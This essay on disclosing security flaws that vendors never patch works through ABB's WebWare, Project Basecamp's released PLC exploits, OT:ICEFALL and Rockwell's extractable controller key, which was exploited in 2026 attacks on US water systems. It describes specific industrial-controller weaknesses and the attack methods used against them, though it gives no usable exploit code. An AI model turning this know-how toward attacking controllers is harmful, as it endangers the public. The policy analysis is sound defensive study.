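# Disclosing vulnerabilities that cannot be patched

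## What disclosure is for, and the ways a flaw can be unpatchable

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker, its users or the general public about a security flaw in the product. Researchers usually disclose flaws so that the maker will repair the product and users will install the repair. Some flaws are never repaired, so the usual case for publishing them needs to be reconsidered.

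WebWare Server was one such product. The engineering company ABB sold it to factories, which used it to gather data from their robots and handle backups. In 2012 two independent researchers, Terry McCorkle and Billy Rios, identified a flaw in it. The details are in CISA's *ABB Multiple Components Buffer Overflow*, an advisory that ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, issued that April. Several WebWare components did not properly check the data that other programs passed to them. Specially crafted input could overflow a region of memory, which might let an attacker crash the program, gain extra privileges or run their own code. The components also took instructions from scripts in web pages, so the crafted input could come from a page on a remote server. ABB investigated and found the same components in other old products. ICS-CERT listed seven products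 in all, including tools for programming robot cells and software that carries data between operators' screens and a robot controller.

The flaw was cataloged in the usual way, as CVE-2012-1801, and ABB scored its severity at 7.7 out of 10. ICS-CERT knew of no exploit aimed at it and thought that writing one would take medium skill. But ABB regarded the products as legacy software near the end of their life, no longer actively supported them, and did not intend to patch them. It pointed customers to documentation on reducing risk, and later released a customer advisory and a white paper. ICS-CERT added its standing advice to keep control systems off the internet, put them behind firewalls and apart from the business network, and use a virtual private network for remote access.

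Within days, Goodin's (2012) Ars Technica article of April 9, *Rise of "forever day" bugs in industrial systems threatens critical infrastructure*, presented the ABB flaw as the latest "forever day", a term that security researchers had coined. It plays on "zero day", the name for a vulnerability that attackers use before the maker has issued a patch. *Forever-Day Bugs*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012), quotes the explanation that forever days are bugs that never get fixed even when the developer acknowledges them, and that some researchers call them "iDays", for "infinite days". In some cases the maker just adds a workaround to the user manual. "They're just not going to get patched," McCorkle said, in a remark that Sonatype's *Most application vulnerabilities are forever day vulnerabilities* (2012) quotes from the Ars Technica article.

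### The terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product or standard that lets someone do what its security rules forbid. CERT/CC, the center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, counts design decisions, configuration choices and changes in a product's environment among the causes, as well as programming errors. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, sometimes only to prove that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. A mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, and ABB and ICS-CERT offered WebWare's owners only mitigations.

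Scanners, advisories and buyers refer to a vulnerability by its CVE identifier, which is its number in a public catalog. A flaw can have a CVE identifier without ever having a fix, as WebWare shows. The KEV catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is a much shorter public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability in detail, typically with exploit code, without waiting for the vendor (the company or project that makes or maintains the product) to fix it. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately first and publishing at an agreed time or after a deadline. The embargo is the period in between, during which those who know of the vulnerability agree to keep it secret. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes a middle option, limited disclosure, in which the researcher announces the flaw and tells users how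 to protect themselves, but withholds the technical detail to slow attackers until a fix is ready and in use.

An embargo and a limited disclosure both allow time to respond to a flaw, and both assume that this time will produce a remedy. If no patch is coming, a researcher who withholds the details until one is released will withhold them indefinitely. An embargo can still be useful while someone works out a mitigation or warns the most exposed owners, but after that it has no natural end.

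### The chain, and where it breaks

The usual argument for publishing is that it puts pressure on the vendor, the vendor writes a patch, users install it, and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. Some practical experience supports the first step. According to CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, vendors who are hard to reach often become easier to reach "after a vulnerability or two is made public without their involvement".

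Without anyone to patch the flaw, the steps fail in different ways. Pressure may still produce something if there is a vendor. ABB, for example, published a white paper for its customers, though nothing in the advisory shows that publicity was the reason. But users have no patch to install, and disclosure can do harm at the last step. When a patch exists, each installation takes a target away from attackers, so what they learned from the publication gradually becomes less useful. Knowledge of a forever day stays useful to them for as long as the equipment is in service and within reach, which in a factory can be a very long time.

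CERT/CC's guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, warns that telling the public about a problem without offering a specific remedy can give adversaries the advantage during the "remediation gap", the interval before a remedy arrives. For an unpatchable flaw, that gap lasts until owners have shielded or scrapped every unit.

That is a strong argument against careless publication, but it is not enough to justify silence. Silence protects owners only until someone hostile finds the flaw independently, and CERT/CC works on the assumption that if one person can find a vulnerability, someone else can too. Owners who have never heard of the flaw also have no particular reason to isolate the machine. Whether publication or silence is riskier depends on how likely rediscovery is and how many owners would act on a warning. Economists and security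 researchers have built formal models of disclosure around quantities like these.

The chain is also weaker than it looks when a patch does exist. In 2025 organizations fully remediated only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are already using. That was down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to full resolution rose to 43 days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes two CISA officials citing these figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. A forever day should therefore be compared with a patch that many owners install late or never, and the difference between the two is smaller than it would be if every owner patched promptly.

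### What publication can still do

CERT/CC distinguishes between a product and its instances. WebWare Server is a product, and the copy running on one PC in one factory is an instance. Coordinated disclosure aims to repair the product once, so that the repair can spread to all the instances. Without a patch, each owner must deal with the flaw separately, and owners differ a great deal in skill, money and attention.

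An owner can either isolate the equipment or replace it. Isolation is cheaper but easy to get wrong. In the WebWare case, an attack could come through a web page, so a factory that blocked incoming connections but let staff browse the web from the same PC would still have been open to attack. Replacement removes the problem but requires buying new equipment and usually stopping production.

Publication also gives defenders something to look for. Once a vulnerability has an identifier and a technical description, scanners can find it on a network, and security teams can write rules that raise an alarm when someone tries to exploit it. More detail improves those rules but also helps attackers develop exploits faster, which is one reason it is harder to decide how much to publish than whether to publish.

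The remaining benefits go mostly to other people. Buyers can choose a different product, and CERT/CC counts better-informed purchasing among the aims of full disclosure. This works best where switching is easy. In 2004, CERT/CC told users to "use a different browser" because of a flaw in the most popular one. The advice was controversial, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* invites readers to imagine the same advice about a phone, a car or a bank. Makers can leave the flaw out of the next generation of the product. Lawmakers can set minimum requirements, but these take years to apply. The European Union adopted its Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. According to TechInformed, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities applies from September 11, 2026, and manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy only from December 11, 2027.

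Publishing a flaw that cannot be patched helps the buyers of the next model, while the owners of the current one bear any extra risk that publication creates. A researcher who says that publishing did good on balance is therefore weighing gains to some people against losses to others. This problem hardly arises when a patch is on its way.

### Four reasons why no patch comes

"Unpatchable" is a loose word. It covers at least four situations:

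- Nobody can change the code or the circuit. An example is the boot code that a chip factory writes permanently into a phone's read-only memory.
- The vendor has gone out of business or refuses to act, as ABB did over WebWare Server.
- The flaw is in a shared standard that has no single owner, such as SS7, the signaling system through which telephone networks exchange calls and text messages.
- A fix exists but cannot reach the equipment. A camera maker may publish new software for a camera that has no means of downloading it.

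No amount of pressure can change the read-only memory in phones that people already own, but a vendor can reverse a refusal to patch, because that is a decision about money and priorities. Vendors therefore have an interest in presenting a refusal as an impossibility. The researcher Dillon Beresford, who in 2012 was still waiting for Siemens to patch flaws in its industrial products, told Goodin that the claim that such flaws cannot be patched seemed to him an excuse, "and a poor one at that". ABB, to its credit, said that it did not intend to patch, without claiming that it was unable to.

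When a flaw is in a shared standard, the difficulty is finding someone to tell. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it published a note on machine-learning classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker can alter the input to any such classifier so that it gives a wrong answer. CERT/CC asked whom it should coordinate with. The researchers who developed the method had not deployed it in products, and nobody had a list of the developers who had. With a telephone standard, the network operators are at least known, but no single operator can change the standard for the others.

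When a fix exists but cannot reach the affected devices, the vendor may have done everything asked of it. Repairing many connected devices means installing new firmware or even replacing hardware, and CERT/CC expects neither to happen quickly, "if at all". Industrial equipment has the same problem, and Schneier noted in 2012 that many control systems have no patching mechanism. A researcher who publishes to shame such a vendor is pressing the wrong party, because the people who can still act are the owners, the installers and sometimes the internet providers.

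### What the official guidance covers

CERT/CC's guide comes closest to answering the question in its advice on vendors that review a report and explicitly decline to act. The reporter's implied obligation to the vendor is then "effectively terminated", and the reporter may publish alone or bring in a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or CISA that mediates between finders and vendors. For a vendor that stops replying, CERT/CC's threshold is at least two weeks of silence despite repeated attempts at contact, plus either the passing of an agreed embargo date or, if there was none, six weeks since the vendor's last reply. A reporter who then publishes should send the vendor a copy a few days ahead. Under these rules, McCorkle and Rios were free to publish once ABB had declined to act.

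The advice settles whether a researcher may publish, but not how much. It leaves open whether to include exploit code, whether to warn owners first, and whether a vendor's refusal should lead the researcher to disclose more (because owners now depend on the information) or less (because attackers will be able to use it for years). CERT/CC's general principle of balancing defenders' ability to act against attackers' advantage is sensible enough, but a researcher with a finished exploit and no prospect of a patch would have to work out that balance alone.

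The newest official text, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), has no passage on end-of-life products or on flaws that will get no fix. CISA and the US National Security Agency published it on July 15, 2026, with partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It is written for suppliers, and it borrows a definition of a supplier as someone "typically responsible for and capable of" investigating reports and developing fixes or mitigations. That describes a working vendor, which many cases of unpatchable flaws lack.

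Parts of the guidance carry over. The agencies accept mitigating controls, such as configuration changes, as appropriate remediation, so a vendor in ABB's position could satisfy them without a patch. They warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since malicious actors may find the flaw themselves. They also tell suppliers not to assume that customers have adequately applied existing mitigations, a warning that applies to any vendor that responds to a forever day with a white paper. Other parts fit badly. The agencies want suppliers to publish a CVE record promptly once they have confirmed and mitigated a vulnerability, and a supplier with no mitigation to offer could read that as permission to wait.

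CISA's rules for the US government's own machines have a similar gap. Its directive of June 10, 2026, gives federal civilian agencies as little as three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, but it does not address vulnerabilities with no available patch, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Researchers have mostly had to decide for themselves how to handle such flaws. In Project Basecamp in 2012, a group working on industrial controllers took the drastic step of releasing exploits for equipment whose owners had little hope of patching it.

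## Project Basecamp: exploits published for industrial controllers, 2012

The equipment was the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that runs pumps, valves and motors. A PLC works in an endless loop, reading its sensors, stepping through its program and setting its outputs. Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a graphical language modeled on the wiring diagrams of the relay panels that PLCs replaced. Each rung is a rule, such as closing the inlet valve when the tank is full. An engineer draws the rungs on an ordinary PC and sends them to the controller over the network, so anyone else who can send new rungs can control what the machinery does. The Stuxnet worm did this to the Siemens PLCs that ran centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz.

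Digital Bond, an American consultancy in industrial control security, wanted to know how other makers' controllers would fare. In *PLC Security*, Dale Peterson named the team his firm had put together. Reid Wightman of Digital Bond led five volunteers: Dillon Beresford, Jacob Kitchel, Ruben Santamarta and two researchers who stayed anonymous. They started with seven devices, but one, a Control Microsystems SCADAPack, stopped working for good early on. That left two from Rockwell Automation and one each from General Electric, Koyo, Schneider Electric and Schweitzer.

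### What the team found

The researchers tried to load their own firmware or ladder logic onto each device, looked for hidden accounts and undocumented functions, and sent malformed data to its network services to see what broke. They found serious problems in every system they tested.

GE's D20ME, a controller for electrical substations that sold for around $15,000, did worst. Its processor dated from 1987 and its operating system had reached end of life in 1999, according to Dale Peterson's *Project Basecamp* (2012). Threatpost (2012) reported hidden administrator accounts and a string of memory overflows. Anyone could also download the D20's configuration file, which contained usernames and passwords in plain text, over TFTP, a file-transfer protocol with no login. An outsider could make the controller run commands by writing to a special location through the same service. An ordinary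 vulnerability scan was enough to crash it. Wightman (2012) said the work took 16 hours.

The Koyo device, a communications module rather than a PLC, accepted unlimited guesses at a short password, and its web server required no password at all. Schneider's Modicon Quantum had 12 built-in administrator accounts and an overflow in its file server that had been documented a decade earlier. It also accepted programs without checking who sent them. The team counted about 200 Quantums connected directly to the internet, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Modicon Quantum Vulnerabilities (Update B)* (2012).

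One of the findings on Rockwell's controllers also applied to other companies' products. The controllers use EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol whose specification required no authentication for many commands, including the command to stop the controller. A product could therefore comply fully with the standard and still accept these commands from an unauthorized sender. Wightman wrote that about 300 companies belonged to the organization behind the standard, so he expected a very long list of affected devices.

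Digital Bond coined the phrase "insecure by design" for weaknesses that are part of how a product is meant to work, such as a controller accepting new logic from anyone who can reach it. The owner's engineers depend on that function, so the vendor can't remove it without taking something away from the customer, as it could correct a programming mistake like a memory overflow. GE's setup software for the D20 used the same TFTP service that Wightman had exploited, so fixing the vulnerability would have broken the software.

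Dale Peterson's *Insecure By Design* (2013) uses the physical key on many PLCs to illustrate the owner's dilemma. When the key is turned to "run", nobody can change the logic over the network. When it is turned to "remote", the owner's engineers can fix a fault at a distant site without driving there, but an intruder who reaches the device can change the logic too. Peterson thought most owners would not give up the convenience. A filter that blocks both commands and new logic has the same drawback, because it stops operators as well as attackers.

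People disagreed about whether such a weakness counted as a vulnerability. Wightman complained that ICS-CERT, the government response team that had handled the ABB WebWare flaw, had redefined the word to exclude problems built into a product's design. He suspected pressure from vendors but admitted this was speculation. Whether or not ICS-CERT held that view, it called the design problems vulnerabilities in its Basecamp alerts, which Wightman counted as a success.

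### The release

Wightman presented the results on January 19, 2012, at S4, Digital Bond's conference in Miami Beach. The team had not notified the vendors or ICS-CERT in advance. On the same day, the security company Rapid7 released a Metasploit module that retrieved the D20's passwords. Metasploit is a free toolkit of ready-made exploits, and according to Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012), people downloaded it more than a million times a year. A second D20 module, for running commands, followed in January. Tenable announced seven plugins for its Nessus scanner so that owners could find vulnerable controllers on their own networks.

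On 14 February, Digital Bond published tools that stopped or crashed EtherNet/IP controllers, collected passwords from the Modicon Quantum and guessed passwords on the Koyo. Two more Quantum modules followed in April. One started and stopped the controller, and the other downloaded its ladder logic and uploaded a replacement, much as Stuxnet had done. Rapid7's *Weekly Metasploit Update* pointed out that, in testing, uploads worked more reliably on a stopped controller, so the two modules together made a dependable attack. In October, Wightman released more tools, for CoDeSys, a widely used piece of controller software.

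### The case for publishing exploits

Peterson wanted a "Firesheep moment" for PLCs. Firesheep was a browser plugin that Eric Butler released in 2010. At the time, websites such as Facebook and Twitter sent login cookies unencrypted, and anyone on the same café Wi-Fi could copy a cookie and take over the account. Researchers had described the problem more than two years earlier, with little effect. Firesheep let people with no technical skill do it. Users protested, and within months the sites offered encrypted connections, which soon became the default.

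Peterson's audience was the executives who ran power stations and pipelines. He denied that he meant to shame vendors, and did not expect shame to work. A consultant could use a Metasploit module to show executives how someone could take over their controllers, and Peterson hoped they would then demand secure replacements and pay for them. This is a better theory than the one critics attributed to him, because it assumes the flaw is permanent and relies on owners buying new controllers rather than on a patch.

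The organizers argued that vendors had already had notice. Peterson told the conference that much of what the team found was something the vendor "already knows about and has chosen to live with". Wightman later gave dates. Schneider had known of a backdoor account in the Quantum since 2006, and the account still worked in 2012. Researchers had shown in 2009 that Koyo's module and a Rockwell controller accepted unsigned firmware. According to Peterson, GE had told customers in a September 2010 service bulletin that it would not address security issues in the D20ME. In a later post, Dale Peterson (2012) traced demonstrations of controllers without authentication back to 2003.

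The treatment of Beresford had also made the team wary. The year before, Siemens and the US Department of Homeland Security, ICS-CERT's parent, had pressed him at the last minute to cancel a talk about vulnerabilities in Siemens PLCs, which he eventually gave at another conference. In *New Siemens SCADA Vulnerabilities Kept Secret*, Schneier wrote that before full disclosure became normal, software companies ignored private reports, called flaws theoretical if the details were unpublished, and issued quick patches only after someone had written an exploit. That history supports publication where a quick patch is possible, but the maker of a controller with a 1987 processor had no such patch to release.

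Wightman's own argument was that a clumsy attack soon, with plenty of press coverage, would be better than a competent one later. He expected someone to misuse the tools, and said he lost sleep over it. But he thought early attacks would be weak, because an attacker who can stop a PLC still can't cause serious harm without knowing what the plant does, and few outsiders knew that in 2012. In five or ten years they might, and if the controllers had not changed, nothing would stop them.

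### The case against

ICS-CERT's Kevin Hemsley challenged Peterson at the conference over the lack of notice. He also worried that many of the flaws were in hardware and design, which would be much harder to address than software bugs. On the same day, ICS-CERT's *GE D20ME PLC Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2012) warned that publishing details before "proper mitigations" exist may put control systems and the public at avoidable risk. In February, Homeland Security officials called Digital Bond and politely asked it to hold back the Koyo tool while Koyo worked on the problem. Wightman went ahead, arguing that Koyo had already had three years.

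If "proper mitigations" meant a fix from GE, ICS-CERT was asking researchers to stay silent indefinitely, since GE had ruled out a fix. But it could still reasonably object that owners should have been warned before the exploits were published. The same alert repeated the agency's standing advice on isolating equipment, and an owner who had been warned could have taken a controller off the internet within days. Vendors had known for years, which is a good reason not to wait for them, but it does not explain why the owners, many of whom had not known, first heard of the problem on the day the first exploit came out.

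How much the modules helped attackers is harder to settle. Control System Security's *Project Basecamp* (2012) gave the simplest defense of publication: anyone who could reach these controllers could already command them, so an attack already took no effort and publication could not make it easier. This is nearly right for a skilled attacker, who would have saved a day or two of work, but wrong for an unskilled one. In Chemical Facility Security News (2012), a blogger who contributed to Digital Bond's site supposed that hundreds of researchers could have found the same flaws, and he wanted government inspectors to use the tools at every high-risk plant. But he also told Peterson that the team had significantly lowered the knowledge an attacker needed and deserved the criticism it would get.

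At an industry meeting in the spring of 2012, equipment owners also pointed out that controllers stay in service for up to twenty years and that nobody expects to retrofit them with modern protection. Obscurity therefore provided some protection, which public exploits removed, although anyone could buy the equipment and study it.

### What vendors and owners did

The first responses were workarounds. Schneider reminded Quantum owners that the product already had a list of permitted network addresses, a key switch and a write-protected memory card. The switch and the card kept the program from being changed, but the controller still accepted commands from the network. GE asked customers to contact their support representatives. It later announced the D20MX, a successor to the old controller, and presented it as the next step in more than 20 years of investment in the platform.

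Customers did not revolt. Peterson was asking "Where is the outrage?" within a week or so of the conference, and by November he was calling the industry's response a complete failure. In Tofino Security's *S4 SCADA Security Symposium Takeaway*, Eric Byres had predicted as much. Of 364 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in industrial control systems since 2001, fewer than half had patches, according to figures that Sean McBride presented at the same conference. Vendors had already been through a year of public flaws, Byres wrote, without hearing their customers complain. (His company sold firewalls for controllers, so he had a commercial interest in the problem, as Digital Bond's consultants did.)

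Owners were more reluctant than vendors to see security features added. At the spring meeting, vendors said they would be glad if owners demanded such features. Owners wanted obvious holes closed, such as fixed passwords, but said they did not want authentication on the devices because of the cost, the delays and the extra work. They thought isolating the network was enough.

The comparison with Firesheep fails here because Facebook ran its own servers and could switch on encryption for every user at once, while a new PLC protects nobody until an owner buys it, stops the process, installs it and tests the plant again. Those embarrassed by Firesheep could fix the problem easily, but a plant manager who had watched a Metasploit demonstration faced a project that Peterson himself estimated would take one to three years. Few secure PLCs were on the market, either. Digital Bond's first client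 in the field had replaced its PLCs in 2009 and, to its annoyance, could choose only among models that were insecure by design.

The certification firm exida was more hopeful. In *How should you react to news of PLC security vulnerabilities?*, it suggested that buyers would respond slowly, through long-term purchasing decisions, and that makers of independently certified products would benefit over the next three to five years.

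### Ten years later

In 2022 the security company Forescout published a deliberate sequel. It called the project OT:ICEFALL, after the stage that follows base camp on the Everest route. (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run physical processes.) The first release covered 56 vulnerabilities in products from ten makers, and CISA listed 17 advisories to go with it. By the time the project ended a year later, the count was 61 vulnerabilities and 13 makers, according to Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*. The company sorted them into four categories:

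- engineering protocols, used to program and configure controllers, that do not properly check who is connecting
- weak cryptography or broken login schemes
- firmware updates that an attacker can tamper with
- normal functions, such as loading new logic, that let an attacker run code of their own

These findings largely repeat Basecamp's. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023) gives the fullest account of the method and counts 53 of the flaws across 45 product families from ten vendors. The researchers captured the traffic to each product, reverse-engineered its software to learn what the messages meant, and checked whether anything protected dangerous operations such as stopping the controller or replacing its firmware. Every product had at least one trivial vulnerability. None of the systems checked for a digital signature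 on new logic, and 78 percent had no signatures on firmware either. Only 17 percent of the devices had a switch with separate "run" and "program" positions, the protection that Peterson had described as common.

Certification had spread, as exida hoped, and 74 percent of the product families held at least one security certificate, but a certificate was little evidence that a product lacked these flaws. Wetzels and colleagues attribute this mostly to how the tests work. Many assessors confirm that a feature exists without trying to defeat it, and they rarely take apart a maker's private protocol. A product can therefore pass a check for authentication even if only the engineer's PC asks for the password and the controller accepts commands from anyone who bypasses the PC. Certification levels also build on one another, so a login that satisfied the lowest level, meant to prevent accidents,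 could count toward the highest, meant to stop state-sponsored attackers, without stricter testing. A plant manager who decided to buy only certified controllers after seeing the Basecamp demonstration might well have bought another insecure one.

Forescout told the vendors before publishing, and one of them delayed disclosure for months because it had no patch ready. Emerson did not accept five of the findings as vulnerabilities and issued no advisories for them, and Yokogawa refused a CVE identifier for unsigned firmware. When a vendor rejected a finding outright, the researchers sometimes published anyway, which left owners with a public record of the flaw but no guidance from the vendor.

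SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* concludes flatly that Basecamp did not work. The evidence for that is good but not complete. Forescout, which sells network monitoring, chose products because they were common at its customers' sites, so it measured what plants were running in 2022 rather than the best equipment available. Much of that equipment was old, and because controllers can stay in service for up to twenty years, many insecure ones would have remained in 2022 even if Basecamp had succeeded. But long service life does not explain why manufacturers were still producing many of these old designs.

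Better products did reach the market. Siemens introduced S7CommPlus, a protocol with encryption and authentication, in 2014, and EtherNet/IP gained an optional extension, CIP Security, that provides both. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) describe the two protocols and their limits in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*. Siemens could not extend S7CommPlus to its older S7-300 controllers, and researchers later found ways to bypass the authentication in one firmware version of a newer model. It is not clear that Basecamp led to these improvements. CIP Security directly addresses one of the team's findings, but the team did not test Siemens products, and Stuxnet and Beresford's earlier work had already given Siemens reasons to act.

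Rodda and Mavroudis also counted 68,243 industrial devices on the open internet, though some were probably decoys set up to study attackers. The most common protocol was Modbus, which has neither encryption nor authentication. About 1,200 Rockwell MicroLogix controllers, from a product line that Basecamp had tested, were running firmware with a critical flaw that had been public since January 2018, although newer firmware was available. Devices on the open internet are likely to be the worst maintained, so the figures are weak evidence about well-run plants. They show that some owners had not kept their devices off the open internet, the simplest precaution that ICS-CERT recommended in 2012.

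Neither SecurityWeek's look back nor Forescout's account of its project names an attack that used the Basecamp modules. This is only weak evidence that the modules did no harm, because many of the controllers did not log such attacks, according to Wightman. Attackers did use the kind of weakness that Basecamp had publicized. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told SecurityWeek that most malware for industrial systems relies on design weaknesses rather than programming errors. In 2024 the FrostyGoop malware cut off heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings by sending Modbus commands, which the equipment accepted because the protocol has no way to check the sender. An attacker could have learned to do that from the published Modbus documentation, without Metasploit.

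Wightman's warning that attackers would improve while the controllers stayed the same held up well. His forecast that an early, clumsy attack would force the industry to change held up less well. Authentication arrived slowly and had its own flaws. One of them, involving a secret key in Rockwell's controllers, became publicly known in 2021 and was a means of attack by 2026.

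## Rockwell's controller key: disclosed in 2021 without a patch, exploited by 2026

Unlike many of the controllers in Basecamp and OT:ICEFALL, Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers check what is connecting to them. Engineers program a Logix controller from a PC running Rockwell's Studio 5000 Logix Designer, and the software and the controller use a cryptographic key to verify each other. The software does not protect this key well enough (CVE-2021-22681), so someone who reverse-engineers the software can extract the key and build a tool that the controller accepts as Studio 5000.

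An attacker with that access can load malicious code onto the controller, copy its program or install new firmware, according to the *Advisory* from Claroty, an industrial security company and one of the flaw's finders. In *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* (2021), CISA rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10, judged that an attack would take little skill, and listed 17 controller models.

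The key identifies the program, not the person using it. As CISA describes the check, an intruder with a genuine copy of Studio 5000 would pass it without extracting the key. This makes it harder to tell what role the flaw played in the 2026 attacks.

### Why there was no patch

Rockwell decided that a patch could not fix the flaw. CISA reported the decision without explaining it, but the design suggests a reason. Every copy of the software needs the key to work, so attackers could extract a new key from a new release in the same way. They could also keep using the old key as long as controllers already in factories accepted it, and withdrawing it would require owners to update every controller and every engineer's PC at the same time.

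A lasting repair needed a different scheme, and Rockwell had one for some products. CIP Security, the optional extension to the EtherNet/IP protocol, lets owners issue certificates or keys for their own equipment and uses no hardcoded key. What an owner could do therefore depended on the model:

- A ControlLogix 5580 with recent firmware could run CIP Security through its own network port.
- A ControlLogix 5570 with recent firmware needed an add-on communication module.
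- For the smaller CompactLogix controllers, the only product-specific protection was to turn the physical mode switch to "run", at the cost of remote maintenance.
- For SoftLogix 5800, Rockwell had nothing to offer beyond its general advice.

The general advice was much the same as what ICS-CERT had given WebWare's owners in 2012, starting with keeping the equipment off the internet. Rockwell also advised owners to block outside traffic to port 44818, which the engineering software uses, and to watch the controller's log for unexpected changes.

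The old scheme was unpatchable because Rockwell could not make the shared key secret again. The term was less accurate for the products, since Rockwell could choose which controllers would support the replacement scheme.

### From private report to federal deadline

Claroty told Rockwell about the flaw in 2019, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. Researchers at Kaspersky and at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea found it independently, which is good evidence that a capable attacker would have found it before long even without disclosure. The public learned of it on February 25, 2021, after an embargo of more than a year. CISA knew of no public exploit at the time.

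In 2024, Rockwell again urged customers to take their equipment off the internet and cited this flaw among the reasons. On March 5, 2026, it confirmed that attackers had exploited the flaw but gave no details. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog the same day and gave federal agencies until March 26 to deal with it. On March 20, Rockwell again told customers to disconnect the controllers.

The catalog entry, which stack.watch's *CVE 2021 22681* reproduces, told agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if none were available. *Rockwell Automation Logix Products* (2026), by the engineering consultancy 1898 & Co., explains that this meant isolating the PCs that run Studio 5000, letting only those PCs connect to the controllers, and keeping a record of these steps. It adds that owners who cannot isolate a controller should consider taking it offline.

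A "remediation deadline" for an unpatchable flaw therefore requires the owner to shield the equipment or switch it off by that date. Either step is harder to verify than a patch and easier to undo. A patched controller normally stays patched, but someone can expose an isolated one again by fitting a cellular modem to give a contractor access. A scanner that checks only the model and software version will also keep reporting the flaw after the owner has done everything Rockwell advised.

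The deadline applied only to the federal government, so a town that ran its own waterworks did not have to meet it. 1898 & Co. advised other operators to treat the listing as a sign that the flaw was a priority.

### What the Iranian-affiliated attackers used

On April 7, 2026, six US agencies, including the FBI and CISA, issued advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. Since at least March, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy. The attackers ran engineering software such as Studio 5000 on rented servers abroad and made "an accepted connection" to controllers reachable over the internet. They copied the project files, which hold a controller's logic and settings, and falsified the data on operators' screens. Some victims suffered disruption and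 financial loss.

The July 22 update described more dangerous tampering. At one site the attackers loaded a project file that kept the ordinary logic but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. FBI and CISA also reported changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. Because turning the mode switch to "run" locks in whatever program the controller holds, the agencies now told owners to check the program first.

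Accounts differ on whether the campaign relied on the extracted key. Claroty said the campaign exploited CVE-2021-22681. In *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities*, a post on the security company Tenable's forum, product team member snarang called the flaw "confirmed exploited" in the campaign but noted that the advisory did not name it. The advisory's April version did name it, but only in the title of an older Rockwell notice that the agencies advised owners to review. The July version dropped the reference and described the victims' controllers as "misconfigured". The agencies added that they were not highlighting a new vulnerability, but this does not rule out CVE-2021-22681, which was already five years old.

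Much of the technical evidence suggests that the attackers could have succeeded without the flaw. They used Rockwell's own software, which already passes the check. One of their Rockwell targets, the Micro850, is not on CISA's list of affected controllers. They also used Schneider's and Siemens's programming software to reach those manufacturers' controllers, which do not depend on Rockwell's key.

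However, in the same month to which the agencies traced the disruption, Rockwell confirmed that the flaw had been exploited, and the agencies pointed victims to the notice about it. It is also confirmed that Iranian-affiliated attackers took over internet-facing Rockwell controllers. Claroty and Tenable stated as fact that these attackers used the flaw, but this is only a plausible inference. Both companies sell security products, and Claroty had found the flaw, so each had some interest in the connection.

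### Minnesota and the summer's water attacks

Four days after the July update, attackers struck the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's treatment plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. Plymouth had communication failures at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. Maple Plain declared a local emergency but kept its services running.

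FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota* explains that state officials' figure of 30 includes any system where investigators found malicious activity, whether or not it lost service. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, all of which were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026). Most of the affected utilities kept operating by switching to manual control.

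Minnesota did not publicly identify the product or the vulnerability involved. The best evidence about the method comes from a July 30 notice from the FBI and EPA, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. The attackers had reached Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses, and turned on and set passwords. Operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

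The FBI had seen this behavior only on those two MicroLogix models, and neither is on CISA's list for CVE-2021-22681. If the Minnesota attacks followed the same pattern, they did not involve the extracted key. The attackers locked the owners out by switching on a protection that the owners had left off, so they did not need to defeat a login either.

*FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (Turan, 2026) reports that at the end of July officials thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible for the summer's attacks on water systems, but had reached no firm conclusion and were examining whether someone had disguised their identity. NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties* (2026) reports that by November US officials and security experts believed Iranian hackers had carried out the attacks. Their belief about who was responsible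 does not connect the attacks to Rockwell's key.

### Five years of notice

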